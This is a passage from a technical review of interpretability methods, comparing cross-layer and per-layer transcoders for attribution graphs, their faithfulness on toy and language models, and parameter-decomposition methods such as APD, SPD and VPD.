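With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinearity left is each latent's own activation function. The input to a latent is then a plain sum of contributions, and an attribution graph displays them. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from latent s to a later latent t has the weight

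A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ(ℓ) is its decoder vector at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the last one before t. J(ℓ→t) is the linear map that carries a vector from layer ℓ to the point where t reads it. If the vector simply stays in the stream at the same token, J only rescales it. If an attention head carries it to another token, J also includes the head's weights.

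The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

### Four mechanisms, one node

An edge adds up a latent's writes at many layers, so the graph does not show how much the latent wrote at each one. For example, in all four cases from the start of the report, the stream holds 2 units along direction d after layer 6. If MLPs do all the writing, the feature is always equally strong when present, and a latent at layer 7 reads d, then a single CLT latent at layer 3 can reproduce every case exactly.

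| Case | Its writes along d at layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Its edge to the layer-7 latent | Latents needed with PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: persistence | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B: cross-layer superposition | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C: amplification | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D: multi-step circuit | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

All four graphs have the same node and the same arrow, but the decoder vectors contain more information. In case A the latent writes at only one layer, so a researcher can use the decoder vectors to distinguish plain persistence from joint writing and amplification. The vectors do not distinguish B from C, because they show what each MLP adds but not what the MLP was responding to.

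Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, while others write strongly up to the last layer. Most fall in between, so persistence alone doesn't explain them. Later MLPs usually add something on the same tokens, though it may belong to a different feature that tends to follow the first.

A model may keep writing a feature at successive layers because the residual stream grows, so a single write shrinks relative to it. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that models use this growth to drown out old information instead of erasing it. The stream also grows in their 18-layer model, and they report that per-layer transcoders represent the repeated writes with similar latents in many layers, where a cross-layer transcoder can use one.

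In principle, a PLT graph can distinguish all four cases. Under amplification, the latents at layers 4 and 5 read d, so arrows connect them to the latent at layer 3. Under cross-layer superposition, they read other inputs, so those arrows are missing. But a PLT is trained only to predict the MLP's output, so if d and the other inputs always occur together, the PLT may read d even though the MLP does not.

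### The Copenhagen chain

The clearest published example of a CLT merging such a chain is the Copenhagen analogy described earlier, where seven steps in the PLT graph became latents at layer 1 in the CLT graph. With the CLT, the researcher doesn't have to group the seven steps by hand. Merging the chain also avoids a problem that Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, where a PLT lacks the right latent at one step and the researcher can't trace the path any further back.

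The drawback is that the CLT graph also hides the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark. Suppose layer 1 writes 1 unit of Copenhagen, which causes layer 5 to write 1 unit of Denmark. Layer 8 then adds half a unit of Copenhagen for each unit of Denmark, and layer 10 adds 1 unit of Denmark for each unit of Copenhagen. The stream ends up with 1.5 units of Copenhagen and 2.5 of Denmark. A CLT can match this with one Copenhagen latent at layer 1, whose decoders write 1 unit of Copenhagen at layer 1, 1 of Denmark at layer 5, 0.5 of Copenhagen at layer 8 and 1.5 of Denmark at layer 10.

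The two descriptions predict different outputs only when someone intervenes. If a researcher erases Denmark just after layer 5, layer 8 of the model has nothing to respond to and layer 10 writes just 1 unit of Denmark. The CLT still writes 1.5, because its latent at layer 1 is as active as before. Such interventions are rare in the training data, so the loss barely penalizes the CLT for getting them wrong.

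Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the model contains the loop, and they leave open whether it does. A PLT could also show a loop that the model doesn't contain, if a latent at layer 8 takes Denmark as its input while the MLP there is still responding to Copenhagen.

### Steps that one latent cannot merge

Some chains can't collapse into a single latent. Take a latent that should fire whenever two digits add up to 5, and suppose that earlier latents represent only the individual digits. Its input f before the activation function is then a sum of one term for each digit, so

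f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)

If the left side is large because both sums equal 5, the right side is large too, and the latent must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4. The CLT therefore needs an intermediate layer of latents for particular combinations.

Ameisen and colleagues found such "lookup table" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes latents for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers inverted the latents for the final 6, the path for the last digit weakened, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. An answer ending in 8 is what one would expect if the model had added 9 and 9. But inverting the latents for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would give an answer ending in 2.

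Such a graph is good evidence for a multi-step circuit, but it may contain fewer steps than the model uses. A CLT could use a separate latent for every pair of digits and connect each one directly to the answer, without forming the general latent for a sum of 5. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that CLTs can rewrite deep circuits as sums of shallow ones.

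### Path length, completeness and replacement

To compare whole graphs, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The average path length is the average number of edges between the prompt's embeddings and the output, weighted by influence. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the embeddings along paths that contain no error terms.

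Ameisen and colleagues give figures for two example prompts, using the 18-layer model and 10 million latents of each kind. The path lengths below are for the Copenhagen analogy. The two scores are for pruned graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose completion is "telephone".

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
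| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Averaged over many prompts, CLTs also had shorter paths and better scores.

In the second example, the completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. A difference in path length could produce this pattern, because errors can enter at more points along a longer path. If 80 percent of the input at each step is free of errors, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80 to the power 2.3, or 60 percent. At 78 percent per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps 40 percent. These estimates are close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but they use path lengths from a different prompt, so they show only that path length could account for most of the gap. If the model itself uses long chains, merging them raises the replacement score but makes the graph less like the model.

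Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through latents. They do not measure faithfulness, which is how closely the graph matches the steps the model carries out. In the table of four cases, the CLT reproduces every MLP output exactly, so there are no error terms and both scores could equal 1 throughout. The graph that omits the amplification would score as high as the graph of plain persistence. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order, so the correct output does not show which one produced it.

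The scores also ignore why attention moves information from one token to another, because the recorded attention patterns are simply part of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues ran their method on a version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the standard case of induction. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained direct edges from latents for "Sally" to latents that promote saying "Sally". It did not show that the model looks for the word that previously followed "Aunt", which is the step that makes this a circuit of two attention layers. A graph could score perfectly without that step. (Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, now also offers graphs that trace attention.)

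### Checking graphs by perturbation

Testing a graph's faithfulness requires changing something in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues usually do this by constrained patching. They change a latent's activation, calculate how this changes its contributions to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs at the resulting values. MLPs after that range run freely, while attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

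On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each latent in the graph across three layers, starting with its own. The Spearman correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.72. Some of that agreement comes from the set-up because, as they acknowledge, the direct effect of one latent on the next follows almost automatically from the weights when attention is frozen. The real test is therefore whether the indirect effects match the predictions.

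The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt links each word to latents for its initial, and links these to latents for "say DA" and "say DAG". Inverting the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for the matching initial and for "say DA". This supports the order of the steps in the graph, at least for groups of latents.

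Constrained patching is much less informative about whether a single latent's writes depend on one another. Suppose a CLT latent writes at layers 3, 4 and 5. Constrained patching over those layers changes all three writes at once and prevents the MLPs from responding within the range. The outcome is the same whether layers 4 and 5 were amplifying layer 3's write or writing independently, so the standard test of a CLT graph can't distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition. Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs because, if layer 4 does respond to layer 3, adding the latent's vector at both layers while letting the MLPs respond would count the effect twice.

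They also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original by perturbing both at a single token and measuring how the change spread through later layers. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even with ideal scaling, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of the squared length unexplained. The discrepancies compound from layer to layer. The direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are the cause, since the original model would renormalise the perturbed stream.

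PLTs had broadly similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. By this test, merging chains does not make CLTs clearly less faithful than PLTs overall. The averages could still hide large differences in particular circuits, such as the Copenhagen loop.

The evidence for individual case studies is coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed groups of related latents, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting a latent to zero often changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. These experiments can confirm that a group of latents has an effect in the expected direction, but not that each arrow has the right weight.

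### Sharing active latents among 36 layers

The latest change to the method concerns how many latents may be active at each layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. The obvious way to apply TopK is to keep the 10 strongest latents at each layer. Cross-Layer TopK instead ranks the latents of all 36 layers together and keeps the best 360 for each token. The score of latent i at layer ℓ is

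sᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0) · ‖dᵢ‖

where zᵢ is its input before thresholding and dᵢ again joins its decoder vectors for layer ℓ and all later layers.

The table compares three designs. The unexplained variance is an average over layers, and the two graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Design | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
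| TopK at each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Pooling slightly improves every measure. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which shows that the graph scores track accuracy only loosely. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU's larger number of active latents, which gives influence more routes around the error terms.

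Cross-Layer TopK assigns 12 to 14 active latents to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16, but only 0.90 to layer 36, the last layer. In the middle of the network, layers that are harder to reconstruct tend to get more latents. When every layer has 10 active latents, the unexplained variance exceeds 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and across layers 5 to 27 it correlates at 0.85 with the number of latents that Cross-Layer TopK assigns.

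This reading fails for the late layers. The count assigns each latent to the layer where it reads, but the latent can write to any later layer. A latent at layer 3 can help predict 34 MLP outputs, while one at layer 36 can help predict only one. The scoring rule adds to the imbalance. If both latents have the same activation and write vectors of length 1 wherever they can, the early one scores √34 (about 5.8) times as high. Layer 3 therefore gets 13.8 active latents, although its output is easy to predict.

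Reconstruction also gets worse in layers that lose latents. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs better than a fixed 10 latents per layer in the first 27 layers, but worse in all of the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues note that 10 latents per layer still leave around 25 percent of the variance unexplained in these late layers, so the layers are not trivially easy to reconstruct.

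The allocation suggests that earlier latents can predict much of what late MLPs write. This could be because late layers mainly amplify existing features, or because they compute new features that depend so closely on earlier ones that a direct write can approximate the result.

Larger dictionaries will reduce the error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that unexplained variance scales as the number of latents to the power −0.16, so doubling the dictionary lowers it by about 11 percent. If the trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents.

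### What cross-layer connections correspond to

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated the method on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in August 2025. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic.

The group also tried to find out why cross-layer connections help. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear, so it passes a feature along in a rotated or rescaled form, which a CLT's later decoders capture. If so, adding a linear map from each MLP's input to its predicted output should give PLTs much the same advantage. These "skip" transcoders predicted MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs, but in GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally lower. In Llama they helped, but less than a CLT did. Lindsey, Ameisen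 and colleagues suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. They list what cross-layer connections mean in the underlying model as an open question.

In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), skip connections improved reconstruction for both transcoders and CLTs. On one acronym prompt, they also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence. CLTs again gave sparser graphs than single-layer transcoders.

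Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. The main obstacle is the compute needed for training, since a CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. They went through the layers in order, and for each latent they selected, they excluded the later latents whose encoders best matched its decoder. This prevents the dictionary from starting with many copies of the same concept. It also removes the most likely links of any amplification chain before training begins, because such a chain consists of later latents that read what earlier ones write. A short path in the resulting graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes few steps.

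### CLTs in current use

Researchers outside the large companies can now train CLTs for small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training them. Using it, the team trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for this model and GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT for the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base.

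An attribution graph can also explain something other than the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used CLTs to trace what makes a linear probe detect a concept such as toxicity. For each prompt they drew one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token, then ablated the latents that appeared in only one of them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the latents specific to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any generated token. Removing the latents specific to the next token changed the token every time and left the average score at 101.8. The two sets of latents evidently have distinct effects in the model, so a graph drawn for the next token can leave out much of the circuit that builds a feature.

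Anthropic still uses CLT latents, and its recent work gives a reason to be cautious about merging latents that look alike. *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two latents in similar middle layers that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the model is asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second mainly feeds into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer when the model is asked about the hex value of green.

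Anthropic looks for such differences by ranking the later latents that each latent connects to. The ranking multiplies the direct weight between two latents by a measure of how strongly they are active together, because many large weights join latents that never fire on the same text. In a test with ten groups of similar-looking latents, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick out the one that would change the model's answer. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing gave 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each latent fires, and 0.381 when it also saw the ranked connections. Latents in a chain like the seven for Copenhagen may therefore have different effects even if they all fire on the same word.

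## Small models whose circuits are known

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT and the PLTs gave different accounts of the same computation. Nobody can check which is right, because nobody knows what steps the language model takes. To check directly, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know, either because they set the weights by hand or because the task can be solved in only a few ways.

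Indirect scores can be badly misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and others, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. This failure would have been easy to miss without the list of true directions. TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting.

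### A two-step Boolean model

For *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which reached an ICML 2026 workshop after first appearing online, the researchers set the weights of a tiny model by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model has two layers, each with an MLP and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

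e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Neuron e outputs 1 when a is true and b is false, and f outputs 1 when b is true and a is false, so e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Neuron i outputs 1 only when e + f + g + h reaches 2, which requires both XORs to be true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

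If a = +1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while f and g are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If d changes to −1, h falls to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. This is a multi-step circuit because the second layer's only inputs are the first layer's outputs.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough latents and sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the output of both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents fired. On average, about two first-layer latents fired per input, and their decoders for the second layer supplied i directly.

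Only eight latents were in use, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four stood for the four combinations of inputs that make the whole expression true and set the intermediate values and the final output all at once. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

A single step can replace two. For example, the unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) fires only when a and c are true and b and d are false, because a − b + c − d is 4 for that input and at most 2 for any other. Three similar units cover the remaining cases where i is true, and the four units sum to i on every input.

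The PLTs kept the second step. The second-layer PLT had nonzero encoder weights only for e, f, g and h, and it fired only when the whole expression was true. Its design did not guarantee this, since the PLT could have learned the same kind of lookup table from the original inputs, which are still in the residual stream at the second layer.

As in the Copenhagen example, the CLT stops matching the model when someone intervenes. If a researcher erases e, f, g and h between the layers, the model's i is always 0, but the CLT still writes 1 whenever the inputs would normally make i equal 1.

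One reader of the study suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. The four-unit table above fails on such inputs. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the model computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four units give 0. The researchers had not run this test on their trained CLT, and replied that agreement on new inputs would not prove that the two circuits match.

### Why training can favour the shortcut

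The usual penalty in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) depends on the joint norm of a latent's decoder vectors, so merging latents reduces the penalty by the same amount as in a crosscoder. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of 2 under a joint norm but 4 under summed norms, the same as four separate latents. A TopK CLT doesn't penalize decoder norms, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

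In the Boolean model, a false account can be sparser than the true one. Five latents that copied the five neurons would each fire on a quarter of the inputs, for an average of 1.25 active latents per input. A lookup table could instead have one latent for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. That latent could write everything both layers need, and the average would fall to 0.75. However, the trained CLT that the researchers took apart had about two active latents per input, more than either of these, so sparsity alone does not explain why training arrived at its solution.

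The researchers considered summed norms the most promising remedy but had not tried them. A reader who used them to train CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active latents were spread across layers. The reader also reported a wider range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the penalty's tanh harder to set.

That tanh may be why the change had so little effect. Suppose a latent with a single decoder of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. Four such latents have a total penalty of 3.05. One latent with four of these decoders has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96 under a joint norm and tanh(4) = 1.00 under summed norms. Merging reduces the penalty to about a third either way, because the tanh has already levelled off.

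Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. With a window of five layers, a CLT for an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. The window would prevent the longest jumps, but a two-step circuit in neighbouring layers, like the Boolean one, would still fit inside it.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in real models, a disproportionate share of their active latents should be in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 latents per layer, and aimed for about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers at every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly too. The concentration therefore comes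 from the CLT's design, not from the activations.

But a CLT that made no mistakes would also show some concentration, because when several layers write a feature together, the CLT can represent it with one latent at the earliest of them, as its designers intended. The peak is also not always at layer 0. It was at layer 16 in the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base with a shared budget of active latents.

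For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared attribution graphs from an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with graphs from Google's per-layer transcoders (PLTs). They used 60 prompts (45, according to the caption of their plot), divided between memorised texts, prompts they wrote and random sentences from the internet. For each layer n, they calculated the share of the positive contributions to the most likely next token that came from latents in layers 0 to n. This share rose roughly linearly with n for the PLTs, but for the CLT nearly all of the positive contributions came from layers 0 and 1.

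Part of this difference comes from how the calculation assigns contributions to layers. A CLT latent that reads at layer 0 and writes at layer 20 counts towards layer 0. The two sets of transcoders also came from different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed.

The most concrete example is the MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents together bring the probability of "sell" close to 100 percent. One group promotes forms of the word "sell". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model combines its general knowledge of grammar with a smaller memorised component that supplies the particular word.

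The CLT graph also has latents for "sell", and one that fires at every comma in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that fire on single tokens or almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence.

There is some evidence that the missing group is real. It fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting its latents to −0.7 times their normal value changed "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The group evidently affects grammar outside the memorised text, and a CLT that omits it leaves out something that can influence the answer.

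This doesn't prove that the PLT graph is right about the original licence. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup there and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the PLTs. They also acknowledge that the Boolean model is a very small test, since a lookup table for 16 inputs is easy to learn. If the model had to check ten XORs instead of two, 21 neurons would be enough, but a table would need 1,024 latents for the true cases alone. A CLT for a large model can't memorise every combination, but it can memorise those that come up often, and a popular licence is a good candidate.

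### Unfaithfulness within a single layer

PLTs can also memorise inputs that the model treats in no special way. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the model has only one layer and computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On each input, most coordinates are 0 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs finds the correct solution, which has one latent for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

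Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This input, p, is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. When it made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognised p as a whole and wrote p as the output:

y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, this latent's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1. It produces all three output values by itself, whereas the correct solution needs three active latents. The ordinary latents for those coordinates rotated slightly so that they no longer fired on p. The transcoder outputs the right values but misrepresents how the model computes them, because the model has no special mechanism for p.

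Such latents appeared only when the data contained a repeated input and the training penalised active latents. The product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined how strongly the transcoder memorised p. The MIT licence is a repeated text, which is another reason to doubt any transcoder that represents it as pure memorisation.

Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, the tables that show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the model's outputs depends only on its own input. The memorising latent makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore added the penalty

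‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which training can estimate cheaply by comparing how the two Jacobians act on random vectors. This removed the memorising latent, though the ordinary latents stayed a little rotated.

The same comparison would reveal the CLT's error in the Boolean model. When i is 1, the second MLP's output changes with e, f, g and h, but the CLT's prediction does not. It is unclear whether the penalty would work in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy it with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Superposition in the MLP should also blur the true Jacobian, so an exact match may not be desirable. Olah describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

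### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders can introduce shortcuts because they replace the MLP with a different network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the model's weights as one long vector θ and looks for component vectors P₁, P₂, … that add up to it. Each component can include weights from any number of layers, so APD can represent a mechanism that spans several layers as a single component.

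Training has three goals:

1. The components should add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and their sum.
2. Few components should be necessary on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps those with the largest contributions, and runs the model with only their sum as its weights. The output should match the original.
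3. Each component should be simple. A penalty on the singular values of its matrices discourages it from using more dimensions or more layers than it needs.

Braun and colleagues tested whether APD could recover a computation spread over two layers. Their model receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, and learns to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and carries xᵢ to the output by itself, so the MLPs only have to add ReLU(xᵢ). The two MLPs have 25 neurons each, or 50 neurons for 100 functions. Training led the model to use several neurons for each function, some in one layer and some in the other, and to use each neuron for several functions.

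To find out which neurons contribute to function i, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input i by how strongly it affects output i. They made the same calculation for the APD components. Individual components closely matched individual functions and used the appropriate neurons in both MLPs. APD made more errors than in a similar model with all 50 neurons in one layer, and in particular produced more components that mixed two functions.

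APD therefore recovered a computation spread over two layers, though imperfectly. Cross-layer superposition also requires the layers to work independently, which this result does not establish. The model uses the same direction to receive input i and to read off output i, so whatever the first MLP adds for that function lies partly along the direction from which the second MLP reads xᵢ. The second MLP may be responding to that addition. The neuron contributions leave out this link, so some of what the two layers appear to write jointly could be the second MLP amplifying the first's output.

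It is also unclear how well the model represents superposition in language models. Braun and colleagues call its behaviour "compressed computation" because they could not establish that it depends on sparse inputs, as computation in superposition does.

### Rank-one pieces and random ablations

APD is expensive, since every component takes as much memory as the whole model. It also works only if the researcher guesses fairly accurately how many components each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

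W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance on the current input as a value g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so it stays intact if g is 1 and may keep any fraction of its strength if g is 0. The model's output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps g low. A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if partly or fully removing it doesn't change the output.

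SPD succeeded on the two-layer model from the APD experiments and on a three-layer model that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. APD had struggled with more than two layers. In both models, the subcomponents of the MLPs' input matrices corresponded to individual functions, and each function had subcomponents in every layer. The neuron contributions were close to those of the original models. They were slightly too large in the two-layer model, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand why.

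In the MLPs' output matrices, by contrast, all the important subcomponents were active for every function, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one large component that spans all the layers. APD had split the output matrix of the one-layer model into about 100 pieces, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a poorly chosen number of active components.

However, SPD does not connect the layers. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and the researchers grouped subcomponents from different layers using what they already knew about each one's function. They leave automatic grouping to later work and report that the results for these models vary with the random seed. They also note that the penalty on importance favours mechanisms within a single layer, presumably because a mechanism spread over three matrices needs at least three important subcomponents.

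Automatic grouping would have the same problem as CLTs, which can collapse successive steps into one. The natural rule is to join subcomponents that are important on the same inputs. If layer 5 turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and layer 8 always turns "Denmark" into "Danish", the rule would merge the two steps into one component. Under this rule, that case would be indistinguishable from two layers independently writing parts of one feature. A researcher could still find the intermediate step by examining the grouped component, because it would contain the actual weights of both layers. This is not possible with a CLT latent that has skipped the step.

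Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a multi-step circuit. Their model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. Its input is a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 128, with a special marker at a random position and again at the end. The model is trained to predict the token that followed the first marker. The task requires an induction circuit, with one step in each layer.

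SPD found both steps. There was one active subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix had 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. Nearly all the subcomponents were important mainly at the positions where the expected circuit would use them.

When Christensen and Smith used only the important subcomponents, the model's output barely changed, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original (a divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second layer). They caution that it is hard to establish the true mechanism even in a transformer this small. They know the circuit from what the task requires, whereas in the Boolean model they set the weights themselves.

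### Parameter decomposition in a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version, VPD, adds adversarial ablations. Besides choosing random strengths for the unimportant subcomponents, it searches for the combination of strengths that damages the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

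An extreme case shows why this requirement is needed. For every text in the training data, one could invent a component that produces the right output for that text and declare all the others unimportant. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The table fails if the unimportant components can be switched on in any combination, because they then interfere with one another.

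This protects against the kind of shortcut the CLT learned in the Boolean model. The model's original weights contain no path from a, b, c and d to i that bypasses the second neuron. Components could add such a path only if other components cancelled it, and removing only some of these components would then change the output.

VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half to four times as many available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In PLTs and CLTs, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD therefore seems much less likely to split one mechanism into ever narrower pieces.

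VPD also needed fewer active units than standard PLTs and CLTs to reach a given prediction loss. This comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each layer. When the training objectives were matched, VPD no longer did better on every measure, though it was less sensitive to differences between training and test conditions.

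The clearest example of a distributed computation lies within one layer. Several heads in the second layer attend to the preceding few tokens, though researchers would usually call only the strongest a "previous token head". VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent with weights in all six heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any of the others had little effect.

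There is no comparable result for a computation spread over several layers. Each VPD subcomponent, like each SPD subcomponent, belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method for clustering subcomponents, which could in principle join those from different layers, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. They also graphed how subcomponents in different layers influence one another, for example when the model predicts a closing bracket. Nobody knows the true circuit for this language model, so these graphs can't be checked against it.

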